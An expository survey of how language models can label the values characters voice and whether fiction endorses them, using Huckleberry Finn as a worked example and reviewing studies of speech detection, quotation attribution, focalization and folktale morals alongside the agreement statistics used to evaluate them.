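# Using language models to label characters' values and authorial endorsement in fiction across training corpora

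## What a label for fiction has to record

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a pretraining corpus, a body of text that often runs to trillions of tokens. Some of that text is fiction, such as novels, folktales and film scripts, in which characters boast, preach and make excuses for murder. Authors often hold none of the attitudes their characters express. Researchers have begun to ask whether a second language model, called an annotator model, could label which values come up in such text, who voices them, and whether the work endorses them. A voiced value is one that someone in the text states or acts on, whether or not the work approves. Endorsement is approval of the value by the narrator or by the work as a whole, and the two may disagree.

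Developers can count the tokens in a corpus and list the websites it came from, but they do not know which attitudes appear in it or how often the surrounding story presents them favourably. Labels would fill that gap, which matters more if training text about AI changes how models behave, as some experiments suggest. The size of the corpora makes labelling difficult. Hamilton (2024) noted in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* that developers had gone from 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3 to upwards of two trillion for newer models, and that sets this large are hard to filter even for unsafe language, which is a much simpler property than endorsement. No published study seems to have labelled authorial endorsement across a whole pretraining corpus, so the evidence comes from studies of parts of the task.

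### One decision, five fields

Labelling one scene from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* requires nearly all the distinctions a label for fiction would have to make. In *Chapter XXXI* of the Mark Twain Project's critical text, Huck has come a long way down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and one of the two swindlers travelling with them has just sold Jim for forty dollars. Huck believes that by helping Jim he has robbed Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm, and that Providence has caught him at it. He tries to pray and can't. So he writes to Miss Watson to tell her where Jim is, and at once feels "all washed clean of sin". Then he remembers how Jim would stand Huck's watch so that Huck could go on sleeping. He says to himself "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears up the letter.

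Huck never revises the belief. When he tells the story afterwards, he still calls what he thought and said "awful thoughts, and awful words", and he blames his choice on having grown up wicked. Most readers nonetheless think the book is written to show that he was right to tear up the letter.

Asking what value the passage expresses will therefore get several answers, each partly right. A usable record has to split the question into five fields. The last covers the implied author, provisionally the author a reader infers from the work.

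| Field | The belief about slavery | The tie to Jim |
|---|---|---|
| The value | Helping a runaway slave is theft and a sin | Loyalty to a friend who has been good to you |
| Who voices it | Huck, in his thoughts and in the letter | Huck, by what he does; he never states it as a principle |
| Does the character act on it? | Nearly: he writes the letter, then destroys it | Yes |
| The narrator's judgement | Accepts it | Calls acting on it wickedness |
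| The implied author's judgement | Rejects it, on the usual reading | Approves of it, on the usual reading |

The second column is there because a character can act on a value that nobody in the story puts into words. Bennett (1974) emphasised this in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, writing mainly about a similar episode in chapter 16. He pointed out that every reason Huck can find favours turning Jim in, and only feeling stops him. Huck goes sick and can't get the words out. Bennett calls this feeling sympathy and keeps it strictly separate from moral judgement. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, thinks this underrates Huck. He reads the motive as already moral, recognisably so even to Huck, and reads chapter 31 in much the same way. Both philosophers think Huck does the right thing, but they would fill in the first field differently, even though that field looked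 easy.

Counting words can help fill in that first field, and many researchers have relied on it. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words sorted by the moral concern they suggest, in 35 of them. Counting the words from such a list in chapter 31 would detect the sin and the praying, and correctly show that religious duty is at stake.

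It would fail on the other four. Forms of "wicked" occur four times in the chapter, each time about Huck, while the cheerful words ("glad", "light as a feather") cluster around the letter that would send Jim back into slavery. Someone relying on these counts alone would conclude that the chapter favours returning runaways.

Matching whole phrases is no better. A boy on the road tells Huck that the reward for Jim is "like picking up money out'n the road", and he means it. A few pages later Huck tells one of the swindlers that he cried over losing Jim because Jim was his only property, but he is lying as part of his scheme to free Jim. A phrase-matcher would record both speakers as treating a man as property, though only the boy is sincere. The third field is just as hard to fill this way, since changing "tore it up" to "sent it off" would reverse the entry but barely change the word counts.

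The fifth field can flip with no change to the page at all. Suppose a defender of slavery had written a cautionary tale about a boy who goes to the bad, and had used this very monologue as the point of no return. Every word of the scene would be the same and the endorsement would be the opposite, because the evidence for it lies in the rest of the book. (The chapter also uses a racial slur throughout, so a blocklist would throw it out together with the work of people who meant it.)

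### Whose judgement it is

The author is the person who wrote the text. *Author*, in the living handbook of narratology, distinguishes that person from every figure inside the text. The narrator is the voice that tells the story. That voice may belong to a character, and it may be wrong, in which case critics call the narrator unreliable. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is both a character and the narrator, since he sits in the raft's shelter with the letter and later describes the scene.

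Focalization is the perspective through which a story presents its events, which may not be the narrator's own. A third-person narrator who takes no part in the action can present a whole scene as one character sees it. When the narration also takes on that character's thoughts and wording, without quotation marks or a "she thought", it is called free indirect discourse. *Tracking Point of View in Narrative*, Wiebe's 1994 paper on getting a computer to follow shifts in perspective, quotes the sentence "This was David's boy" from a novel. The sentence is about a girl called Casey, whom another character has mistaken for a boy, and the narration states the mistake as fact.

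A character's value judgements can appear in the narration in the same way. In another of Wiebe's examples, Zoe has just lost her temper with Joe, and the next line of narration is "Joe Bunch was awful." The judgement is Zoe's, so an annotator who attributes it to the narrator has filled in the fourth field wrongly. Wiebe's algorithm assigned each sentence either to a character or to objective narration. To keep the problem manageable, she left out stories with an overt narrator, as well as irony that does not originate with a character. Those limits were sensible, but they exclude most of the cases the fourth and fifth fields are meant to record.

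The American critic Wayne Booth introduced the term "implied author" in 1961, in *The Rhetoric of Fiction*. He was arguing against a view, going back to Flaubert and Henry James, that required authors to be neutral and dispassionate, according to Schmid's *Implied Author* (2013). Booth answered that no author can be. However impersonal a writer tries to be, the reader "will inevitably construct a picture" of the sort of person who would write this way. Readers base this picture on everything the writer chose, including the events, the narrator, and who comes out of the story well. The picture is the implied author, and its norms are the norms of the work. The implied author has no voice of its own, so an annotator will never find a sentence in which it speaks.

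A label for what a work endorses can't simply record what the real author thought, because the two can differ. Schmid describes the late Tolstoy as much less convinced of many of his ideas than the implied authors of his late works. He also says that Dostoevsky showed a remarkable understanding, as a novelist, of ideologies that he attacked as a journalist. Booth later wrote, in Fathom's *Hypocrisy about Hypocrisy*, of authors who try to project someone wiser and more skilful than themselves.

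For a reading tour that began in 1895, Twain drafted an introduction to the chapter 16 episode, describing it as one where "a sound heart & a deformed conscience come into collision" and conscience loses. Holton quotes it in support of his own reading. The introduction is good evidence about Twain, but he wrote it ten years after the novel and about a different chapter, so it doesn't settle the fifth field for chapter 31. Twain also put a notice at the front of the novel threatening to banish anyone who looks for a moral in it.

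Work on language models has already used the concept of the implied author. Hamilton sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts meant to evoke implied authors who differed in education, ethnicity, gender and other traits, and then grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated the same names and tropes whichever author the prompt specified. But shared vocabulary measures style and subject, so two implied authors could match on it perfectly and still disagree about a moral question such as slavery.

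### Whether endorsement has one right answer

If readers construct the implied author, different readers may construct different ones, and endorsement may have no single right answer. Schmid defends the concept but grants most of this. He says the implied author rests on signs in the text, but each reader notices and weighs them differently, and even one person's successive readings yield different implied authors. He also reads *The Brothers Karamazov* as having a split implied author, one half defending God and the other undermining that defence. An annotator who had to label that novel "approves" or "rejects" would have no good way to choose.

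Kindt and Müller take this point further in *The "Implied Author"*. It is description to say that Huck tears up the letter, but saying that the work admires him for it is interpretation, which requires some theory of what gives a text its meaning. They object that the term "implied author" lets critics move from description to interpretation without stating such a theory. They would drop the term from description. For interpretation, they would have critics either say "author" and argue about what the author intended, or say something like "textual intention" and spell out the rules for finding it. Schmid also reports their complaint that neither Booth nor his followers ever showed how to identify the implied author of a given text. This is the most serious problem for a labelling project, because annotation guidelines are supposed to provide such a procedure. Appealing to the author's intention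 is not much help either, because a great deal of the fiction in a web corpus is anonymous or pseudonymous, and a folktale may have no individual author.

Not all readers admire Huck. Holton mentions philosophers who see him as deeply flawed, largely because he goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous games at Jim's expense in the closing chapters. Booth opened a later book with Paul Moses, a colleague who had objected to teaching *Huckleberry Finn*. The critic Eugene Goodheart connects that opening with a wider challenge to the novel in the early 1960s.

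Some answers are still wrong, because the text limits what a reader can justify, which is why Schmid prefers to speak of "reconstruction". Someone who claims that the implied author of chapter 31 wants Jim returned has to explain why a list of Jim's kindnesses appears just as Huck is deciding. But some works probably have more than one defensible answer, so the sensible entry for the fifth field is the share of readers who gave each answer, with a single verdict only where nearly all of them agree. Lanser, a theorist whom Schmid cites, has called for less debate about implied authors and more testing of how readers arrive at them.

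### Two lists of values

The first field needs a fixed vocabulary so that annotators use the same terms for the same values. The studies mostly take this vocabulary from one of two psychological theories. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Moral foundations theory has five concerns, each paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation.

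Of the 92 papers that Vida and colleagues surveyed, 49 build on moral foundations theory and six use Schwartz's theory of values. Sixty-one never define their moral terms, and some treat "morality", "value" and "moral foundation" as synonyms. Thirty-two use data from Twitter and nine from Reddit. The person who voices a value in a social media post usually holds it, so one label can stand in for all five fields. A method that works well on such posts may therefore never have needed to distinguish the five fields, as labeling fiction requires.

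Both schemes describe what people care about, not what is right, and both are coarse. In Schwartz's terms, Huck's belief about runaways is conformity, perhaps tradition, and his tie to Jim is benevolence. In terms of foundations, the belief draws on authority and sanctity, with some fairness (he thinks he has cheated Miss Watson), and the tie is care and loyalty. Neither scheme has a category for the idea that one person may own another, so a count of "authority" across a million stories would not show what the people in authority demanded.

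### Measuring agreement

Researchers check an annotator model by comparing its labels with gold labels, the human-assigned labels that serve as the standard. They first need to know whether the human annotators agree with one another. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Chance matches inflate this figure when one label is common.

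Say two readers each judge whether the implied author approves of the hero's conduct in 100 stories. Both answer yes for 84 stories and both answer no for 4. On 6 stories only the first says yes, and on another 6 only the second does. They agree on 88 per cent. But each of them says yes 90 times out of 100, so two people answering at random at those rates would both say yes 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82 per cent agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

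κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.33 is poor. If each reader had split the stories evenly between yes and no, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 88 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Endorsement labels are likely to be lopsided, since in most stories the author sides with the hero, so a high percentage agreement alone is weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

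Kappa in this form covers two annotators and unordered categories. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement, but it works for any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Vida and colleagues used it to check their own survey. They hired two annotators to answer 14 questions about each of 25 papers, compared the answers with their own, and got an alpha of 0.707, which they call substantial. Krippendorff advised a minimum of 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. The annotators were also classifying academic papers, which generally try to state their meaning directly.

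A low alpha can result from careless annotators, vague guidelines, or a story that careful readers understand differently. The cause matters for the fifth field, and someone has to examine the disagreements to identify it.

When annotators score or rank stories, say by how strongly the narrator approves of revenge, researchers often use Spearman's rho, which compares only the order in which two annotators place the stories. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A model that scores every story two points higher than human readers do will still get a rho of 1, so researchers can't use rho to check whether the scores themselves match.

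F1 is the usual score for comparing a model's category labels with gold labels. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. For the label "approves", precision is the share of stories the model labelled "approves" that have that gold label, and recall is the share of stories with that gold label that the model found. Common labels can inflate F1. If 90 of 100 stories have the gold label "approves" and a model gives that label to all 100, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 1 and its F1 for "approves" is 0.95. Its F1 for the other label is 0, so its macro-F1, the unweighted average over the labels, is 0.47.

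## Who is speaking and whose view is given

An annotator has to work out whose words a passage contains before recording who voices a value and how the narrator views it. A program does this in three steps. It finds the passages that reproduce a character's speech, thoughts or writing, assigns each one to a character, and decides whose perspective the rest of the narration follows. Researchers have mostly built and tested these steps separately.

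### An early set of rules

Work on perspective is older than large language models. Wiebe's 1994 algorithm assigned each sentence to a character or to objective narration. It could sometimes use a tag such as "Dennys thought", but it relied on weaker cues for the many sentences without one.

Some of the cues were in the sentence itself. Wiebe listed 34 classes of wording that can express a character's attitude, including exclamations, questions, sentence fragments and verbs such as "seemed". She also recorded whether the sentence was about an action or about a private state, such as hatred or belief, that an onlooker can't check. The other cues were contextual, namely whose view the earlier sentences had given and whether a paragraph or scene had ended since. Some wording counted only in certain contexts. For example, a verb in the progressive ("was riding") counted as a sign of a character's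 view only if the previous sentence, in the same paragraph, already gave a character's view.

Wiebe quotes a family quarrel in which the narration gives Zoe's thoughts about her sister, followed by several lines of shouting and then the sentence "There was no use arguing." No word in that sentence points to Zoe, and her father spoke last, but the sentence is correctly attributed to her because she is the last character whose view the scene has given.

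Wiebe tested the algorithm on 450 sentences from each of two novels, the western *Lonesome Dove* and a children's book, *The Magic of the Glits*. It mislabelled 55 sentences from each, or 12 per cent. The test was generous, because Wiebe entered the features of each sentence by hand, judged the answers herself, and accepted the algorithm's label wherever she found either reading reasonable. Plain quoted speech, which is easy to mark as objective, also made up 28 per cent of the first sample and 51 per cent of the second. The algorithm did worst when the perspective moved to a new character. In *Lonesome Dove* it mislabelled 9 of the 36 sentences that made such a move, even when it had the correct labels for everything before them.

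### Finding the speech

Wiebe could take quoted speech as given because her novels put it in quotation marks. Most researchers who work on English fiction do the same, and many treat this step as simple data cleaning. Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh (2026), in *NightmareDiscourseBench*, argue that it is harder than it looks. They define direct discourse as the verbatim report of a character's words, and divide it into three kinds:

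- direct speech, which includes talking to oneself;
- direct thought;
- embedded text, such as a letter, an advertisement or a quoted poem.

Huck's letter to Miss Watson is embedded text. "All right, then, I'll go to hell" could be speech or thought, since he says it to himself.

A program that identifies dialogue by its quotation marks can miss speech or mistake narration for it. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, from 1740, has no quotation marks around its speech. Pamela writes "Said he, Why don't you wear your usual clothes?" and carries straight on, so the program will miss every line of dialogue in the book. In the opening paragraph of Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, the narrator explains that in New York it was "not the thing" to arrive early at the opera. The quotation marks are ironic about a social rule, but the program will extract the phrase as dialogue and remove it from the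 narration. A few words hardly affect a count of dialogue, as Carroll and colleagues concede. Losing them matters more for a label that records the narrator's judgement, because ironic quotation marks are some of the best evidence of that judgement.

Carroll and colleagues reviewed the three public English test sets with hand-marked speech, LitBank, Quote Annotator and RiQuA, and found that they consist overwhelmingly of canonical nineteenth-century novels, with a bias towards realism. LitBank covers the most authors but samples only the start of each book, where the prose is often tidier and dialogue tends to be sparser. The sets also differ on what they count as speech. LitBank leaves out the words of a talking parrot in Kate Chopin's *The Awakening*, while Quote Annotator includes everything between quotation marks, even ironic phrases and titles.

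Carroll and colleagues built their own set from passages they expected to be difficult, with long speeches, letters, narrators inside narrators and various styles of quotation mark. Two trained students marked up the passages independently, and a specialist in narrative theory resolved their disagreements. The students marked the same spans 96 per cent of the time on average, and 79.5 per cent of the time on *Pamela*, so people find the task fairly easy even without quotation marks. The team then ran BookNLP, a widely used program for analysing novels that finds speech by its quotation marks, on all four sets.

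| Test set | Contents | BookNLP's mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LitBank | Openings of 86 novels, 1719–1922 | 0.88 |
| RiQuA | Short stories and parts of three novels | 0.85 |
| NightmareDiscourseBench | Samples of about 3,000 words from 12 novels, 1740–1902 | 0.77 |
| Quote Annotator | Six whole novels, 1788–2011 | 0.74 |

The new set was not the hardest, which surprised its makers. On Quote Annotator, the program did very well on three novels but scored only between 0.5 and 0.6 on the other three, so the average doesn't reflect its score on any of them. The program scored highest on the set made of openings.

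None of these figures can safely be assumed to hold for a pretraining corpus. The new set is mostly nineteenth-century fiction, because its makers wanted texts they could share freely. Only 15 of its 621 marked passages are direct thought, and the comparison with BookNLP covered only speech. Carroll and colleagues worry most about the many books that are neither canonical nor deliberately experimental, which may break the usual conventions quite often without anyone noticing. Amateur fiction from the web probably belongs in this group. Carroll and colleagues are developing a method based on a large language model, which would not need to rely on punctuation.

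### Assigning each speech to a character

Once a program has found a line of dialogue, it is easier to identify the speaker if the narrator says who is talking. Researchers call a quotation explicit when the narrator names the speaker, as in "said Mrs. Bennet" in *Pride and Prejudice*. A quotation tagged "said he" is anaphoric, and the reader has to work out who "he" is, a task known as coreference resolution. A quotation with no tag is implicit. These may appear in quick exchanges, where readers identify the speaker by following the turns of the conversation.

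The main test is the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus, in which annotators marked the speaker of 37,131 quotations in 28 English novels from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) used it to test Llama 3 8b, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They cut each chapter into overlapping chunks of 4,096 tokens and numbered the quotations. They gave the model a list of the characters with all their aliases and had it reason step by step before naming each quotation's speaker in order.

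Llama identified the speaker correctly 90.6 per cent of the time on the first 22 novels. BookNLP+, an improved version of BookNLP and the best earlier system, scored 78.5 per cent. An older version of ChatGPT, which other researchers had prompted with one quotation at a time, scored 71 per cent. Llama's whole lead over BookNLP+ came from quotations without a named speaker, where it scored 89.1 per cent against 68.9. On explicit quotations, which name the speaker, it did slightly worse than BookNLP+, with 94.7 per cent against 98.6. Michel and colleagues also tested whether Llama had memorised the novels, and concluded that memorisation did not explain most of the gain.

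They then annotated a novel published after Llama's training data ended. The larger Llama 3 70b made 3 mistakes in 1,442 quotations, but the book was easy, since BookNLP+ got 98.5 per cent on it, slightly more than Llama 3 8b. A single new novel can show that a model doesn't need to have seen the text before, but not how well the model would do on a more difficult one.

A newer and much smaller system, described in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026), has since outperformed Llama 3 8b. It uses ModernBERT, an encoder (a model that represents text numerically but doesn't generate it), trained to compare every quotation in a 2,000-token window with every character mention in that window. It identifies the speakers of all the quotations in one pass, whereas most earlier encoders processed each quotation separately. The comparison below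 covers the same 22 novels and includes *GraphLit* (2026), a system that adds a learned numerical profile of each character.

| System | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit | All quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookNLP+ | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 78.5% |
| *GraphLit* | 93.0% | 85.9% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 8b, run again | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| ModernBERT, whole window at once | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 94.5% |

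The new system also processes a novel in under half a second once the preparatory work is done, more than a thousand times faster than Llama on the same hardware. But Llama, a small model from 2024, is the only language model in the comparison, so the results don't show how the large models of 2025 and 2026 would do.

All of these scores come from tests that gave the systems more help than a corpus would. The systems received a correct list of characters, and the scores leave out characters who speak fewer than ten times. Michel and colleagues ran a second test on passages from LitBank without supplying a list. The system got an F1 of 77.5 for grouping quotations by speaker, against 68.1 for standard BookNLP. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 94.5 because the measures differ, but Michel and colleagues call it far from perfect. Even with the list, about 2 per cent of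 quotations had no usable mention of the true speaker in the window, and no method that chooses among the mentions can get those right.

The remaining errors are especially harmful to a study of values. Implicit quotations are common in conversation, and characters often state their beliefs while arguing with someone who believes the opposite. If a program mixes up the turns in such an argument, it will attribute each speaker's values to the other.

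### Whose view the narration follows

A reader can know who every name and pronoun refers to without knowing whose view the narration gives. In Wiebe's example, "He hated holidays" may describe the man's feeling from his own point of view, or it may be another character's thought about him. Even a speech tag can carry a perspective. In another of her examples, the third-person narration uses "Daddy said" because the scene follows his daughter Laura and uses her word for him.

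*Says Who?* (Hicke, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could label focalization, using three categories from the theorist Gérard Genette. The prompt defined internal focalization as narration from a particular character's perspective, including that character's thoughts and feelings. In external focalization, an outside narrator reports what anyone could observe. In zero focalization, the narrator is omniscient and can enter any character's mind.

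The test material was 256 paragraphs of at least 50 words, 16 from each of 16 Stephen King novels. Three annotators labelled each paragraph without seeing the rest of the book. Most of the annotators had degrees in literature, but their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.55 for the first 96 paragraphs and 0.65 for the remaining 160. Both values are below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions.

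Some of this disagreement came from vague instructions. The annotators had no rule for quoted speech until after the first batch, when the team decided to count it as external. Other passages were harder to classify. In *The Girl Who Loved Tom Gordon*, a lost child called Trisha "could see" slash marks on a fallen tree. Anyone there could see the marks, but the narrator describes them as something Trisha sees. The annotators agreed to count such passages as internal whenever a word like "saw" or "heard" tied the information to a character. This convention is sensible, though another team could reasonably have chosen a different one.

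The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got an F1 of 84.8 per cent against the agreed labels, with no examples in the prompt. Plain logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 300 labelled paragraphs, reached 71.8, so a good part of the task is possible without much understanding of the story. GPT-4o's overall figure gives more weight to common categories. Its F1 was 88.7 for internal focalization, 84.8 for external and only 36.2 for zero, for a macro-F1 of about 70. Nine of the seventeen models and baselines never used the zero label. The score for zero is uncertain because the evaluation set contained few such paragraphs, but it matters because zero focalization means an omniscient narrator, which folktales often have, and these narrators are the most likely to comment on the characters in their own voice.

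Hicke and colleagues also looked for a way to tell which labels to trust. They measured GPT-4o's confidence by the probability it assigned to the first token of its answer, which OpenAI's interface reports as a logarithm. The first token is enough because the three possible answers begin with different tokens. Confidence averaged 0.96 on paragraphs where the human annotators had agreed, 0.91 where they had not, and 0.72 on paragraphs that GPT-4o labelled differently when asked again.

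An auditor could use this measure to choose which paragraphs to send to human readers, but it would miss many difficult ones, because the gap between 0.96 and 0.91 is small compared with the spread within each group. The measure is not a good way to choose between models, since GPT-4-turbo was more confident on average than GPT-4o (97.2 per cent against 95.0) but less accurate. Consistency is also a poor guide. GPT-4o's labels barely changed when the team repeated the same prompt (an alpha of 0.94), but alpha fell to 0.74 when they reworded it.

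The team then had GPT-4o label every sufficiently long paragraph in the 16 novels, about 20,000 in all. By its labels, most of the books are mainly internal. *The Eyes of the Dragon* had 27.7 per cent zero focalization, and no other novel had more than 9.3 per cent. That fits the book's omniscient fairy-tale narrator, even though the model is weak on that category. The labels look less convincing for *Dolores Claiborne*, where the model marked 18.2 per cent of the paragraphs as external although Dolores tells the story herself. Some of those may be errors, and others may result from the rule about quoted speech or from a definition that mentions both an outside narrator and observable facts, which don't always occur together.

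The scheme's "internal" label means that the narration follows a character, but unlike Wiebe's algorithm, the scheme doesn't identify which one. A project labelling values would need a further step, with its own error rate, if it wanted to know whose judgement a paragraph gives.

### When narrator and character share a sentence

Free indirect discourse is the hardest case because it expresses a character's attitude in the narrator's grammar. One of the paragraphs that divided the annotators, from King's *Wizard and Glass*, concerns what follows "if the boy had had the impertinence to begin an affair" with a young woman attached to the Mayor, and mentions his "incredible slyness". It reads as the thinking of Jonas, a character who had taken the boy and his friends for harmless brats. A program that attributed "impertinence" to the narrator would record that the narrator disapproves of the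 boy.

The first two steps do not prevent this mistake. Programs that look for direct discourse are designed to skip such sentences, and attribution programs work only on what the first step has found. The paragraph therefore reaches the third step as ordinary narration, and avoiding the mistake depends entirely on the focalization label.

It is unclear how often models get that label right for free indirect discourse. Wiebe's algorithm dealt with represented thought, her term for much the same thing, but her results combine it with plain reports such as "Zoe was angry at Joe", which name the character and the feeling. She left out represented speech as too complex. Hicke and colleagues' annotators agreed to count passages like the one about Jonas as internal, but the team's F1 for internal focalization covers both those and much easier passages. Hicke and colleagues note that other researchers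 have trained classifiers to recognise free indirect speech as its own category, but they don't score it separately themselves. A model with an overall F1 of 85 per cent could therefore score much lower on these sentences.

Even a correct label would show only that the disapproval is Jonas's, not whether the narrator shares it, since authors use free indirect discourse both to win sympathy for a character and to mock one.

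### How errors multiply

If each of the three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and errors at different steps are independent, all three will be right for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of items. If a fourth step labels the value itself, also with 90 per cent accuracy, the share falls to about 66 per cent.

Labelling a line of dialogue requires only the first two steps. BookNLP found 79 per cent of the direct speech on the new benchmark, and the best attribution system is right 94.5 per cent of the time, so together they would find and correctly assign about 75 per cent. This estimate is generous, because the attribution figure comes from easier books and a ready-made list of characters. A record of endorsement requires all three steps, because it has to compare what a character says with how the narration treats it. None of the studies described here ran all three on the same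 text, so the 73 per cent figure is only illustrative.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If three steps are each 90 per cent accurate, the share of fully correct items could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if no two steps ever fail on the same item, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together. Errors that occur together leave more items fully correct, but they can be concentrated in one kind of fiction. For example, if ten of 100 equally long novels had no quotation marks, and a pipeline got everything wrong in those ten and everything right in the others, it would be 90 per cent accurate overall but useless for fiction without quotation marks. If such fiction also tended to express different values, perhaps because it was older or came from another country, the totals for the whole corpus would be biased, and labelling more text would not remove the bias.

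Mistakes can also spread from one sentence to the next. In *Lonesome Dove*, Wiebe's algorithm made 27 errors that it would have made in any case, and 28 more only because it had mislabelled something earlier. Its error rate was 6 per cent when it had the correct context before every sentence and 12 per cent when it relied on its own output. Published scores for a single step are usually more like the 6 per cent figure, because researchers give the program correct answers to the earlier steps.

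A large language model could avoid some of this by reading a whole scene and giving the speaker, the perspective and the value in one answer. The attribution results suggest this might help, since both Llama 3 and the ModernBERT system did better by resolving many quotations together. But when a single answer is wrong, it is harder to tell whether the model misread the value or gave it to the wrong person, so an auditor would still need gold labels for each step.

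## The values characters act on: a study of 2,697 folktales

Characters often show their values through their actions, and a language model can rate those actions without first finding every line of dialogue and matching it to a speaker. In *Probing Narrative Morals*, Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) gave a model one whole story at a time and asked about the main character's actions. They compared its answers with those of human readers, then applied it to 2,697 folktales from 55 countries. Their questions fill in two of the five fields that a label for fiction needs, the value and whether the character acts on it. A separate rating, from villain to hero, comes closest to recording endorsement.

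### The questions

The folktales come from a public collection in English, much of it translated, and average 1,916 words. GPT-4o first identified the main character of each tale, or several if they seemed equally important. Human annotators reviewed its choices in the validation stories and found no errors. Rating only main characters keeps the task manageable, but it omits villains who aren't main characters.

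The model then received the story again with a question about that character's actions. The questions follow moral foundations theory and cover both conduct that upholds each foundation and conduct that violates it.

| Foundation | Conduct in keeping with it | Conduct against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Respecting authority | Disrespecting authority |
| Care | Caring for others; showing the importance of responsibility to others | Causing harm to others |
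| Fairness | Acting from a sense of fairness | Cheating or lying; acting from selfishness or self-interest |
| Loyalty | Loyalty to a family member; to a tribe or country; to some other group | Betraying someone |
| Purity | Adhering to a moral, religious or cultural code | Cruelty; aiming to create chaos |

Mitran and colleagues say that the questionnaire has 16 items. Fifteen are about actions, and the sixteenth seems to be the hero-to-villain rating.

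Answers run from 1, "not at all relevant", to 5, "extremely relevant", meaning the foundation is among the most important factors in the character's decisions. Under the instructions, a character scores 1 either for giving the foundation no thought or for acting against it. So a hermit who never meets a king and a rebel who burns down the palace both score 1 for respecting authority. The question about disrespect distinguishes those two, but not every foundation has such a clear opposite. Someone who works on a holy day, for example, breaks a religious code without being cruel or trying to cause chaos. Their purity ratings would match those of a character in a story that never mentions religion.

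The wording is even more awkward for the questions about bad conduct. A model that applied it literally could give a character who defies every authority she meets a 1 for disrespect, because she is acting against the foundation.

The last rating measures how positively the story portrays the character, from 1 for a villain to 5 for a hero. Mitran and colleagues included it because a story may celebrate someone who harms others, or portray a helpful character as naive.

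### Agreement with human readers

Five undergraduates from North America, all with training in literary studies, rated the main characters of 50 stories after several rounds of practice with a codebook. They answered 735 questions, which is 49 times 15, so it seems one story was left out. Their answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, far below Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.67. Mitran and colleagues call this agreement moderate and argue that some disagreement is natural when people interpret stories.

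They then used Spearman's rho to compare five models' ratings with the average of the readers' ratings. The models were GPT-4o and four small open models: Google's Gemma 2 (nine billion parameters), Mistral (seven billion), and two versions of Meta's Llama (eight billion and three billion). The first column below gives the average correlation between pairs of readers. The second is an estimate, explained after the table.

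| | Two readers | One more reader and the average (estimate) | GPT-4o | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.409 | 0.56 | 0.318 | 0.418 | 0.168 | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| Care | 0.585 | 0.72 | 0.648 | 0.594 | 0.431 | 0.393 | 0.099 |
| Fairness | 0.523 | 0.67 | 0.656 | 0.734 | 0.494 | 0.343 | 0.164 |
| Loyalty | 0.508 | 0.65 | 0.561 | 0.545 | 0.340 | 0.319 | 0.172 |
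| Purity | 0.369 | 0.52 | 0.355 | 0.480 | 0.252 | 0.287 | 0.284 |
| Hero to villain | 0.699 | 0.80 | 0.830 | 0.757 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 0.170 |
| Published average | 0.515 | 0.66 | 0.586 | 0.561 | 0.366 | 0.329 | 0.178 |

GPT-4o's 0.586 and the readers' 0.515 measure different things. The first is the model's correlation with the average of five readers, and the second is the correlation between individual readers. Each reader's rating combines what most readers would notice with that person's own quirks and mistakes. This noise affects both sets of ratings when two readers are compared, but much of it cancels out in the average. Any competent rater would therefore correlate better with the average than with a single reader.

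The size of this advantage is easy to estimate. If every pair of readers correlates at *r*, one new reader should correlate with the average of *k* others at about

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With five readers and an *r* of 0.515, this gives 0.515 × √(5 / 3.06), or about 0.66. The formula assumes equally reliable readers and is only approximate for rank correlations. By this estimate, GPT-4o agrees with the average less than a sixth student would on all five foundations, and much less on authority and purity. It agrees slightly more than a sixth student would only on the hero-to-villain rating. But with about 50 stories, small gaps in either direction are weak evidence of a real difference.

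It isn't clear that GPT-4o was the best model, either. The six scores listed for GPT-4o average 0.561 and those for Gemma 2 average 0.588, nearly the reverse of the published averages. Gemma 2 also scores higher on authority, fairness and purity. Gemma 2 is small enough to run cheaply, so this would matter to anyone planning to label a large corpus. Both models' scores are probably a little high, because Mitran and colleagues chose their prompt's wording partly by how well it did on the same validation stories.

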